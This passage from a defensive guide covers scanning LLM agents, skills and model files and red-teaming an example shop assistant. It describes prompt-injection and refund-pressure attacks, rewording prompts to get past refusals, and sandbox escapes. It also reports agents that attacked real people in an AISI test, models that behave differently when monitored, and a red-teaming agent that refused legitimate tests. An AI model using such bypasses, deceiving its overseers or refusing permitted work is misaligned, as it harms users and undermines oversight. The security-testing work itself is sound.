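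The surest way to check a credential is to try it, although this is no longer purely static. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) searched 238,180 public agent skills for secrets and tested those they could. They report 12 working credentials, although their breakdown by service adds up to 14. Either number is tiny for a collection of that size. They suggest that developers take more care with code they know is public, so private repositories may be worse.

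### Tool descriptions and what the tools really do

A model chooses tools by their names and descriptions and normally doesn't see their code. An attacker who controls a description can use it to give the model instructions. Agent Audit has a command that connects to an MCP server, lists its tools without running them, and searches their descriptions for such instructions and for suspicious web addresses. It also compares tool names across servers, since an attacker may offer a tool whose name resembles that of a trusted one.

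Scanning descriptions cannot catch a tool with an innocent description and harmful code. Santra and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that returns a forecast but also reads a credentials file and sends its contents in a web request. Earlier studies they cite found a mismatch between description and code in 10% to 13% of cases. Some mismatches are attacks, and others arise because a developer changed the code and forgot to update the description.

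ACaM, their scanner, derives what an agent can do from the code of its tools and does not trust the descriptions. In the example of the news tool and the preferences tool, which together leak an access token through a shared variable, it finds the leak in five steps:

1. It labels each channel that carries data. The environment variable holding the token is secret because of its name, the network is public, and the shared variable starts as internal.
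2. It analyses the tools that write to a channel before those that read from it. The news tool writes the token to the shared variable, so the variable's label rises to secret.
3. It asks whether each tool leaks a secret. A language model judges that the news tool does not, because it sends the token only to the news service that needs it. The preferences tool does not leak anything by itself, so ACaM records its answer as "no, unless another tool puts a secret in the shared variable".
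4. It checks that condition against the results for the other tools. The news tool does put a secret there, so the answer becomes "yes".
5. It searches the completed graph and reports the whole path: environment variable, news tool, shared variable, preferences tool, outside server.

The conditional answer in step 3 lets ACaM analyse each tool separately and still find leaks that require two tools. ACaM had an F1 score of 0.983 on 24 agents whose capabilities Santra and colleagues had labelled by hand. Picking the best of several language-model methods for each agent gave an average of 0.814. ACaM's static analysis alone scored 0.934, so most of its accuracy came from ordinary program analysis.

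They then ran ACaM on 43 unmodified agents from public repositories. It reported 123 paths that could lead to code execution or exposed credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each path exists in the code. It also reported about 1,800 less severe paths, which only a language model checked. In 1,692 of these, outside text could reach the model, which is hard to avoid in an agent that reads web pages or email.

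The strongest evidence is the ten paths the researchers exploited on their own copies of the agents. Six let them run code of their choice. Three of these passed an attacker's input to a Python interpreter with no sandbox, two loaded a file an attacker had altered, and one ran a script the model had written. Another exploit resembles a weakness in the order-support assistant. An agent's order lookup made its identity check optional, and the researchers obtained other customers' records in two of four attempts.

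All ten attacks worked on a small model with little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the blunt versions, but all ten worked once the researchers reworded the prompts. The researchers did not test larger models, which might resist more of the attacks. A better model would not help with the two altered files, because their code runs when the agent starts.

ACaM reads only Python source, so it could analyse the assistant's own four tools but not a remote tool whose code it does not have, such as an MCP server that a supplier ran. It also does not handle deliberately disguised code. Santra and colleagues assume an attacker who hides behind a misleading description, not one who writes code to defeat the scanner. ACaM is cautious in that it never treats a filter as making data safe, but it can still miss a leak when a program builds a file name as it runs, because it then does not know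 which file the program will open.

### Agent skills

A skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, usually called `SKILL.md`, and sometimes scripts and other resources. An agent loads it when it seems relevant to a task. Rule-based scanners look for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. Scanners that use a language model also check whether the skill's actions suit its stated purpose.

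Rules have difficulty separating malicious skills from legitimate ones because legitimate skills also install programs and ask for access tokens. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills presumed safe. A Sentry scanner that uses a language model caught the most malicious skills, 98.4%, but also flagged 937 of the popular ones. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, flagged four of the popular skills but caught only 21.6% of the malicious ones.

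The ranking changed on the 703 malicious skills from real public collections, where VirusTotal caught 87.9%. Most of those skills told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite containing malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them. Antivirus engines are good at detecting that kind of attack, but they have little to detect when the attack consists only of instructions to the agent. The rules in Cisco's scanner caught 46.9% of attacks in scripts but 18.7% of those in instructions.

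Results for one scanner can also vary greatly between studies. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, both tested Cisco's scanner without its language model, as Guo and colleagues had:

| Study | What the scanner read and what counted as an alarm | Malicious skills caught | Safe skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
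| Truong-Le and colleagues | Whole skill, any alert | 91% | 55% |
| Guo and colleagues | Whole skill, tool's own rules | 36% | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | Main instruction text, serious alerts only | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The studies also used different skills, so we can't tell from the table how much each choice mattered. Still, it shows that a skill scanner's recall means little without its alarm threshold and false-alarm rate.

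False alarms matter more because malicious skills seem to be rare. Holzbauer and colleagues studied 27,111 skills that five scanners had examined. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33. The researchers then had a language model compare 2,887 flagged skills with the documentation and code around them, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The true share may be higher, because the model read short extracts and an attacker could write a convincing project around a malicious skill.

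Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 skills are malicious. At the rates in the table's first row, Cisco's scanner would catch four or five of them and flag about 547 harmless skills, a precision below 1%. Truong-Le and colleagues built a system that gives a language model both static alerts and records of what the skill did in a sandbox. It caught 68 of their 80 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 60 safe ones. At those rates it would still flag about 83 harmless skills in every 1,000, for a precision of about 5%. A team choosing a few skills could manage that rate of false alarms, but it would create a lot of work for the operator of a large collection.

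Scanners also miss instructions in files they do not read. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five scanners on 36 skills with instructions hidden in their images, and none flagged more than 11.1% of the skills. A clean result may also go out of date. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories. An attacker could have registered the repositories' names and replaced the skills after a scanner had passed them.

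### Model files

The order-support assistant calls a hosted model, so it has no model file to scan. It would have one if the team downloaded, say, a small model to sort incoming email.

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call it with arguments from the file. Ordinary models need these instructions to rebuild their layers. An attacker can name a function that runs system commands, and the command runs as soon as somebody loads the file. Safetensors, a newer format, avoids the problem by storing only the model's numerical weights.

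Pickle is becoming less common, but many repositories still contain it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) looked only at popular repositories from the year to June 2026 and found them in 9.3%. Much of the difference probably reflects older models that people still download.

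Most model scanners read the pickle instructions without executing them and compare the imported functions with a list of dangerous or safe ones. ModelScan, which uses a list of dangerous functions, missed 9 of 84 malicious models in tests by Kellas and colleagues and flagged 16 of 252 safe ones. Five of the missed models used functions not on its list. A restricted loader allows only a short list of safe functions. PyTorch's version blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 95 of the safe ones. Users who need one of those 95 may turn the protection off.

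A scanner may also fail to reach a verdict. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) built 135 groups of test files, 70 malicious and 65 safe. ModelScan was right every time it gave a verdict, but it gave one for only 67 groups and did not finish analyzing 48 of the malicious ones. ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, caught all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 safe ones. Many of these false alarms were partly reasonable, because the files used features that could run code, although they did nothing harmful.

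Software that treats a missing verdict as a pass would let ModelScan's 48 unfinished cases through. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face treated missing verdicts this way, displaying the label "Safe" on malicious test files in a format that none of its scanners supported.

Qin and colleagues try to reduce both kinds of error by looking at how a file uses each function. Their scanner, DITTO, simulates the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then assesses whether each import is used to rebuild the model. On 959 safe and 92 malicious models, it missed no attacks and flagged 0.7% of the safe models. They built this benchmark themselves and included a type of attack they had discovered, so DITTO may do less well on other tests.

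Choosing Safetensors avoids most of these judgements, but a team still has to check the other files in the download. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers often keep the old pickle copy beside the Safetensors file. Some adapted versions of recent language models also come with a small pickle file that records the training settings.

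## Red teaming the running application

Static scanning can find the order-support assistant's unguarded refund tool and overly broad database account, but it cannot show how often an attacker could get the model to exploit them. A red team has to attack the running assistant to find that out. OWASP AI Exchange describes a procedure for this that starts with choosing what to attack.

### Scope and threat model

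The team first lists the application's agents, tools and data sources, and every place where outside text can enter. For the shop's assistant, those places are customers' messages, supplier pages and stored fields such as delivery notes. The likely attackers are customers and people who can edit a supplier's page. Neither group has the shop's passwords, so the team can leave attacks that use stolen passwords to an ordinary penetration test.

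The team then turns its general worries into specific attacker goals that a test can check, such as reading another customer's order, sending order data to an outside address, or getting more than $100 in refunds on one order.

Before attacking the assistant, the team should check that its controls work in normal use. If the assistant pays $150 to any customer who asks for it, an attack that obtains $150 has not bypassed any control. OWASP AI Exchange also advises teams to decide in advance how much the tests will cover and to report any gaps as findings. If the team runs out of time to test delivery notes, its report should list them as untested.

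### Choosing and tailoring attacks

A team can start from a public collection of known attacks or the set included with a testing tool. It checks that the collection covers the main strategies, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, confusing it about who is speaking, and encoding a request so that a filter does not recognise it. It also sets aside attacks whose success the shop could accept, such as getting the assistant to write a limerick, which costs nobody money.

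Generic attacks are not enough for an application with its own tools and data. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, give the example of a banking chatbot, which needs attacks about banking. They warn that an attack success rate can mislead when the attacks don't fit the application, or when it is the only basis for comparing two different applications.

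To tailor its attacks, the assistant's team goes through the tools and asks what each could do for an attacker. Static results can also suggest targets, as in the tools AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer. The team ends up with two main attacks:

- An instruction hidden in a supplier's page tells the model to email another customer's order to an outside address.
- A customer asks for a refund above the limit and keeps asking, with a new reason each time, for up to ten messages.

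The refund attack needs a whole conversation. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, because a model that refuses a request the first time may comply by the tenth.

The team can then have a program vary each attack by swapping in synonyms, changing the formatting or encoding parts of the text. This mainly tests the filters. OWASP AI Exchange gives little credit to an application that resists only some variations, because tools for generating variations are widely available and serious attackers will use them.

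Thousands of working attacks may be variations of a single one. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then attacked both versions with three methods they had not seen. At worst, the version trained on PISmith's attacks fell to 19 of 40 attacks, and the version trained on RL-Hammer's fell to 11 of 40.

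The researchers think that a tool keeps rewording a trick once it finds one that works. Both tools had checks to force variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, so a tool could pass them by changing capital letters. Forty tasks is a small sample, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. It seems better to count the distinct techniques that worked than the successful messages.

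### Delivering attacks the way an attacker would

The team sends the refund requests through the same chat interface that customers use. If it sent them straight to the model, it would skip any filters in between and might report attacks that those filters stop. The test copy also needs the same permissions as production. If its database account could read only one customer's rows, the supplier-page attack could not leak anything, and the test would miss a weakness that exists in production.

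The model version has to match production too, because models still differ widely in how well they resist attacks. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that includes a prompt-injection test. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, 15 attacks were enough to compromise the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time and the worst, an open model from Nvidia, 94.3% of the time.

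When testing an indirect attack, the text has to travel the same route as real data. For example, the team can put a hidden instruction on a copy of a supplier's page and let the assistant fetch it. Pasting the instruction into the prompt would bypass the fetching code, which may remove hidden text, cut the page short or put a warning around it. The team should confirm that the instruction reaches the model before testing whether the model follows it. Otherwise, 200 failed attacks might only mean that the fetching code deleted the text.

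Applications that search a document collection need the same testing. Testers plant text in documents, add them through the normal upload process, and then ask realistic questions. They should use several documents that might plausibly come up, not just one that will always rank first.

A realistic test can cause damage outside the test environment. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test with open internet access. AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

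The assistant's team can avoid most of this risk by connecting the tools to test systems and leaving everything else as it is in production. Outgoing email goes to a mailbox the team controls, refunds go to a dummy payment account, and the customer records are fictional. The team also resets the database before each run so that text left by one attack can't affect the next.

### Testing the controls without the model

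Some tests do not need the model. A tester can call the refund tool directly and ask for $101, or log in with the assistant's database account and request another customer's order. Both attempts succeed the first time, and the tester does not need to repeat them 200 times because the refund code and the database permissions behave the same way on every call.

Calling an application's tools directly can reveal a missing access control that the model's refusals would hide. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a small practice chatbot with two users, an administrator and an ordinary user who was supposed to have access only to a weather tool. The application put each user's permissions in a note to the model, and no code checked them. Scripted attacks as the ordinary user mostly failed because the model usually refused. One direct call to the document tool under that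 user's name would have exposed the missing check.

The same applies to document search. The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to query the search index with different users' credentials, without going through the model. If the index returns a document to a user who shouldn't have access to it, the application fails the test, even if the model would not have used the document.

Direct tests take little effort, so it makes sense to run them first. However, they don't show whether an attacker can reach the weak control, and they can miss attacks that combine permitted steps. For example, the assistant is allowed to fetch supplier pages, read orders and send email, and the supplier-page attack requires only those permissions.

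### Deciding whether an attack worked

OWASP AI Exchange recommends pairing each attack with its own oracle. The simplest kind is a text pattern. In one of the Exchange's examples, the attack asks for a person's phone number and the oracle looks for any series of digits in the reply. This check is fast and free, but on the order-support assistant it would flag every order number and miss a phone number written out in words.

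Pattern matching finds leaks more reliably when the testers make up the secret themselves. The assistant's team can invent a customer whose name and order number appear nowhere else, then search all outgoing email for them. The search could still miss a leak if the model paraphrased the order.

An agent's reply can look normal after a successful attack, so the refund oracle reads the dummy payment account instead. It has to add up all the refunds on an order because the limit applies to the whole order, and two $60 refunds would exceed it. For the supplier-page attack, the team can also log every database query to find runs in which the model read another customer's order but never sent it.

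Logs don't show whether a reply contains dangerous advice or a promise the business would have to honour. Most automated tools use a second language model to judge such replies, because human review is slow. That model makes mistakes. It may count a refusal in a helpful tone as a successful attack, or miss an attack that succeeded in a less obvious way.

NVISO's test gives an example of judge error. The judge's results put the chatbot's resistance at 93.33% of the attacks, but a manual check found a success that the judge had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. Those percentages imply 15 attacks, of which two succeeded and the judge caught one. Two successes are far too few to estimate how often this judge is wrong, but the example shows why someone should also read a sample of the attacks that apparently failed, since checking only the reported successes would not have revealed the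 missed one.

The judge's stated reason for flagging the attack it did catch was that the chatbot's reply claimed to contain a confidential file. A model can invent the contents of a file it never opened, so a log of tool calls would have been a better oracle.

When attacks rarely succeed, even a good judge can distort the result. Let *p* be the true success rate, *r* the share of successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly reports as successes. The reported rate is then

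*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose an attack really succeeds in 6 of 200 runs, and the judge has *r* = 90% and *f* = 2%. The judge would catch five or six of the real successes and report about four false ones. The reported rate would be 4.6% instead of 3%, and about 40% of the reported successes would be false. A person can check nine or ten reports in a few minutes, so the false alarms are easy to remove. Any missed success is harder to find, because it is among the other 190 runs.

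### How many runs are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 5% of the time will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so a team that tried it ten times would probably conclude that it doesn't work.

To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack succeed at least once, the team needs enough runs to bring (1 − *p*)^*n* down to 0.05, where *p* is the attack's success rate per run and *n* is the number of runs. For an attack that succeeds 5% of the time, *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the team needs 59 runs.

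| True success rate | Chance of missing it in 10 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 3% | 74% | 99 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The same formula also works in reverse. If an attack has failed in all *n* runs, the largest success rate reasonably consistent with that result is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about −ln 0.05 / *n*, or roughly 3/*n*. After 200 runs without a success, the team can be 95% confident that the attack's success rate is below about 1.5%, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

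The assistant's team gets these results:

| Attack | Delivery | Oracle | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak another customer's order | Instruction hidden in a supplier page | Outgoing email contains the invented customer's order | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Win an oversized refund | Persistent requests in chat | More than $100 paid on one order | 11 of 200 (5.5%) |
| $101 refund | Direct call to the tool | Payment made | 1 of 1 |
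| Read another customer's order | Direct query from the assistant's database account | Rows returned | 1 of 1 |

With 200 runs, the 95% confidence intervals for the first two rates are roughly 1% to 6% for the leak and 3% to 10% for the refund. The intervals overlap a lot, so the refund attack's higher rate is only weak evidence that it succeeds more often. If the team had run the supplier-page attack only ten times, it would have had a 74% chance of seeing no leak.

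Rates are also easy to confuse when people count attempts differently. Gray Swan's prompt-injection figures are for 15 attacks, while its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports some other tests as the chance of a break in one attempt. An attack that works 5% of the time on one attempt has a 54% chance of working at least once in 15. In the assistant's results, one run of the refund attack is a whole conversation of up to ten messages, so the 5.5% rate is per conversation, not per message.

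The 3/*n* bound covers only the exact wording of the attack that the team ran, because a differently worded attack has its own success rate. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured how much these rates vary. They had GPT-4o generate 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against an application simulated by the same model. Most attacks succeeded rarely or never, but a smaller group succeeded much more often. Some pairs of attacks with very similar meanings also had quite different rates.

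GPT-4o is an old model, so the rates themselves no longer matter much, but the variation still matters because an average can hide it. A 5% average over 100 attacks could mean that every attack works one time in 20, or that five attacks always work and the rest never do. The second case is much worse for the shop, because an attacker who finds one of the five can use it every time.

An attacker who adapts can also do much better than tests with a fixed list of attacks suggest. In the research that Zorz describes, the team built a system for training agents to resist injection and used it on two small models. Standard attacks succeeded against these models less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers that kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers chose those tasks for being weak spots,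 but a team that ran only the standard attacks would have overestimated the models' resistance.

Repeating attacks leaves fewer runs for new ones. A reasonable compromise is to try many different attacks a few times each, then repeat the ones that worked or came close. The final success rate should come only from the later runs. The first round tends to select attacks that did well by chance, so including those runs would make the rate look too high.

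Models may also notice that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes evidence that models sometimes perform differently when a monitor is present, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report. This can make a model look worse as well as better. In an OpenAI study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), six models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in a test than in comparable real use.

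### Weighing the results

A success rate is only part of a risk assessment. OWASP AI Exchange asks testers to judge how bad the outcome is and how likely an attacker is to try, and to assume that attackers already know the attacks. The refund attack is likely to be tried, because any customer can open a chat and argue. One customer could also try many times, and at a 5.5% success rate per conversation, 20 conversations give a 68% chance of at least one oversized refund.

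The supplier-page attack takes more effort because someone has to get text onto a page without the supplier or the shop noticing. After that, the attacker can wait. If 100 customers ask questions that lead the assistant to read the page, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%, and the expected number of leaks is three.

The shop's response time also matters. If a refund above $100 alerts a member of staff who can cancel the payment within the hour, the shop may lose nothing. An alert does much less to reduce the harm of the leak, because nobody can recall an email that has already reached a stranger. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing high-impact outcomes just because they seldom occur in testing. What rate is low enough for release is a separate decision.

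The team should run harmless requests through the same set-up and check that they still work. A filter that blocks every supplier page would stop the supplier-page attack and bring the leak rate to zero, but customers could no longer find out when their kettles will arrive.

### People, scripts and agents

A skilled tester can run the whole campaign by hand, reading the application's replies, guessing why an attack nearly worked and changing the approach. Srivastava and colleagues note that manual red teaming is slow and expensive and does not scale well to frequent tests. At five minutes per conversation, the 200 refund runs alone would take a tester almost 17 hours, most of it spent on repetition.

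A scripted tool can automate repetitive testing. NVISO used Promptfoo, which pairs modules that generate attacks for a given weakness with strategies for delivering them. One language model writes an attack, the application replies, and another model judges the reply. When NVISO switched on a strategy that keeps refining failed attacks, the share of attacks that the chatbot resisted fell to 73.3% (11 of 15). Two more attacks succeeded than before, which could be chance. Scripts are easy to rerun after each change, but their coverage depends on which modules the tester chooses.

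Some automated tools also search for new attacks. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that attacks agents only through the outside data they read, and its only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded. The tool picks a promising template from a collection of attacks, and a small model shortens, expands or rewords it, or combines it with another. The tool scores the new version by its success rate, with a bonus for working on a task where earlier versions failed, which encourages more varied attacks. Its attacks succeeded 71% of the time against an agent using o3-mini and 70% against one using GPT-4o, nearly twice the rate of the benchmarks' own attacks. Both models are now well out of date.

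An agent can take over more of the work, including the choice of attacks. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe one built by their company, Dreadnode. An operator states the goal in plain language, and the agent picks attack methods, writes a program to run them, scores the replies and prepares a report. In their case study, published in May 2026, the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout, covering 68 goals. The attacks consisted of 7,727 trials and took about three hours, and no human wrote any code.

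Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, the share of attacks that produced a finding of any severity (573 of 674). The judge classed only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full successes and another 20 as partial. That leaves 152 findings, the same as the number rated low severity, so the 85% seems to include 152 attacks that the judge classed as refusals. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged them, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can be wrong.

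The speed is also less impressive than it appears. Llama Scout is a mid-size open model that Meta released in April 2025, and the agent used three of its more than 45 attack methods and four of its more than 450 prompt transformations. Dheekonda and colleagues estimate that a full assessment takes days, compared with weeks of manual work, but they did not have a human team do the same assessment.

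For a team testing an application, the study's main limitation is that the target was a bare model. The goals concerned harmful content and bias, and the model had no tools to misuse and no other customers' data to leak. The study is good evidence that an agent can organise hundreds of attacks with little human effort, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the agent would find weaknesses in the order-support assistant.

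Evidence on how agents compare with people is mixed. Dheekonda and colleagues cite an earlier study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 participants on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The participants who used automation may also have been more skilled. Interviewed in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said skilled people still did better on novel chains of exploits and on social engineering that depends on context. He also said the agent sometimes refuses to put together legitimate tests because its underlying model treats the goal as harmful.

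His view of novel exploits may already be out of date. In a test reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, devising new techniques as they went. An older model failed every time. The median run of the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The target was a network, not an AI application, and the models' safeguards were off, so the price is only a rough guide to what an agent-run campaign might cost. Still, it suggests that the cost of the attacking model will rarely be the main obstacle.

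The main constraint is more likely to be the time of people who can interpret the results. Dreadnode's agent reported 232 critical findings in an afternoon, and somebody has to work out which are real, which are duplicates and which matter to the business. For the order-support assistant, it is probably best for people to write the threat model, the oracles and the first few tailored attacks. Scripts could then run the 200 repetitions, and an agent could look for attacks nobody had thought of, inside a copy of the system where it cannot email a real customer.

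## Using static results to direct dynamic tests

The order-support assistant's red team chose its attacks by asking what an attacker could do with each of the assistant's four tools. Many agents have dozens of tools, and nobody can think through every combination by hand. Testers can instead use static analysis to list the paths that lead to dangerous operations, then use dynamic tests to try to make the running application follow each one.

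Directed greybox fuzzing is "directed" because the fuzzer targets particular places in the code, and "greybox" because it monitors part of what happens inside the program and uses this to choose its next input.

### From a path to a confirmed effect

For the assistant's database tool, the method would work like this:

1. Static analysis starts at `db.execute` and works back to the database tool and the model call that triggers it.
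2. A language model reads the names on that path and writes a customer's message that should lead there, such as a question about a late order.
3. The test system sends the message and records which functions and tools the assistant uses. Suppose the trace shows that the assistant fetched a supplier's page and never queried the database. The generator rewrites the message and tries again.
4. Once a message reaches the database, the test system adds a harmless test value and an oracle checks the effect. For example, the query might return the order of an invented customer.

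Static analysis identifies which inputs can reach the database, so the tester does not send thousands of messages that never get there. Running the application then shows whether the model will write an unsafe query and whether a check in the code stops it. If the query gets through, the tester has a working example that a developer can rerun.

### AgentFuzz: aiming at one dangerous operation

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) describes AgentFuzz, which starts from a hand-made list of dangerous functions, such as those that run code, query a database or request a web address. It finds each place where an application calls one of them, then traces the calls backwards and records the class and method names along the way. A language model uses those names to write a request in plain English. For example, if the path runs from a `calculator` tool to `eval`,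 a Python function that runs text as code, the request asks the agent to work out a sum.

Component names are useful because developers choose them to describe what each component does. They also help when static analysis finds only part of a path. Python programs often choose which function to call while they run, so a scanner may fail to connect a tool to the code that receives the user's message. AgentFuzz can still write a request using the names in the part of the path that the scanner found.

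In one vulnerable agent, the model could choose between a web search, a document search, and a document search with a permission check. Only the last of these ran part of its input as code, and only if the input contained a certain marker. A first request to search the documents might lead the model to the ordinary document search. AgentFuzz has to recognise this as a near miss, so it gives each request a score:

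*F* = 0.5 × *S* + 0.5 × *D* − *P*

- *S* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the names in the trace match the names on the path to the sink.
- *D* is 1/*x*, where *x* is the number of steps in the program's control flow between the sink and the closest point that the run reached. If the scanner knows no route from there to the sink, *D* is 0.
- *P* is a penalty that grows by 0.2 each time AgentFuzz picks the same request and by 0.1 each time it picks any request for the same path. It stops AgentFuzz from getting stuck.

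Suppose the request that reached the document search has an *S* of 8 and another that reached the web search has an *S* of 2. If the scanner found no route from either tool to the sink, *D* is 0 for both, and the scores are 4 and 1. AgentFuzz would work on the document request first. With these weights, *S* can add up to 5 points and *D* only about 0.5, so meaning affects the score much more than distance does. When Liu and colleagues removed *S*, AgentFuzz found 27 vulnerabilities, compared with 26 when it picked requests at random and 34 in the full version.

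AgentFuzz can change a request in two ways, and a language model chooses between them. The first is to change the request's meaning, in this case by asking for a search with a permission check. The second is to change the request so that it satisfies a condition in the code. A constraint solver, a program that finds values to satisfy a set of conditions, calculates an input that contains the marker. AgentFuzz then replaces the words in the request that ended up in the tool's input with the solved value. When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz adds a harmless test payload and reports a vulnerability only if the payload arrives at the dangerous function.

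Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, with a limit of five minutes for each of 828 dangerous calls. It found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents. All 34 were real, whereas an earlier tool that searched for paths in the code raised 332 false alarms. The findings have received 23 CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for known flaws, although one passage of the paper gives the number as 27. Model fees were about $7 or less per agent.

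A harmless payload can overstate the risk, because a model that forwards a test value may refuse to forward a real attack. The researchers therefore replaced the test payloads with realistic ones by hand, and all 34 vulnerabilities were exploitable. They needed extra wording to get past the system prompt or the model's refusals in 14 cases and had to escape a sandbox in five. The agents ran on GPT-4o. A current model would probably refuse more often, but an attacker who found other wording could still reach the unguarded code.

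### ChainFuzzer: flaws that need several tools

AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single request can trigger. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that appear only when an agent uses several tools in sequence. In its example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent searches the web for a patch, downloads it, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but whoever controls the downloaded file can run code on the user's machine.

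ChainFuzzer first looks for sink tools, whose inputs can influence a dangerous function. It then works backwards to find tools that could feed them data. It links two tools if one returns something that the other accepts, such as a web address, or saves data that the other can later read or run. Many of these links make no practical sense, so a language model discards chains that no realistic task would involve. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the remaining chains by hand and found every link correct in 183 of them.

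The agent may not follow the intended chain of tool calls, since the model decides which tools to use. ChainFuzzer writes an initial request for the steps in order, runs the agent, and records each tool call with its arguments, its result and the model's reasoning. If the agent departs from the chain, a language model compares the trace with the intended chain and explains what went wrong. The agent may have needed a file that did not exist yet, passed on the wrong value, stopped to ask for permission, or chosen a different tool. ChainFuzzer then edits only the part of the request that caused the problem.

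Suppose the intended chain in the order-support assistant is to fetch a supplier's page and then look up an order by the product code on it. The trace shows that the assistant fetched the page but asked the customer for the code. ChainFuzzer would add a sentence telling the assistant to use the code on the page. If the assistant then asked for confirmation, ChainFuzzer would add that the customer has already agreed. It keeps making such additions until the assistant follows the whole chain five times in a row or the budget runs out.

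Wu and colleagues ran each request for the 200 chains ten times. The original requests led the agent through the intended chain in 27% of runs, and the repaired requests did so in 95%. The share of requests that worked five times in a row rose from 9.5% to 92.5%. Most of the early failures therefore came from the wording of the requests, and a tester who stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly concluded that most of the chains were unreachable.

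Once a chain runs reliably, ChainFuzzer inserts a harmful value into the user's request or the outside data that a tool reads. If the model refuses to pass the value on, ChainFuzzer changes the value's form and tries again. On a sample of confirmed vulnerabilities, this raised the share of successful attempts from 18% to 89%. ChainFuzzer had already triggered every vulnerability in that sample, so 89% is probably too high for paths in general.

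ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 open-source agents tested, and 302 of those vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. The 20 agents ran on GPT-5.1 and had 998 tools between them.

ChainFuzzer's total of 365 vulnerabilities is hard to compare with AgentFuzz's 34, even though 13 of the agents appear in both studies. AgentFuzz stops testing a dangerous call once it has triggered that call. ChainFuzzer found only 199 sink tools, so some of them must have more than one vulnerability, and one good guard on such a tool might fix them all. ChainFuzzer's oracle for command injection, which accounts for 121 of the 365, is also fairly lenient, because it requires only that the harmful value reach the function that runs commands.

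Who controls the input also matters. In 225 cases the harmful value came from the user, which is serious when strangers can use the agent through a website, but less so when the user owns the machine it runs on. In the other 140, the value came from outside data, as in the supplier-page attack, but ChainFuzzer had also tuned the user's request to keep the agent on the intended chain. A real attacker who controls only a web page cannot do that. These 140 cases show that the path exists, but a red team would still have to measure how often ordinary customers' questions lead the agent to follow it.

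### AgentDoS: using up memory and disk space

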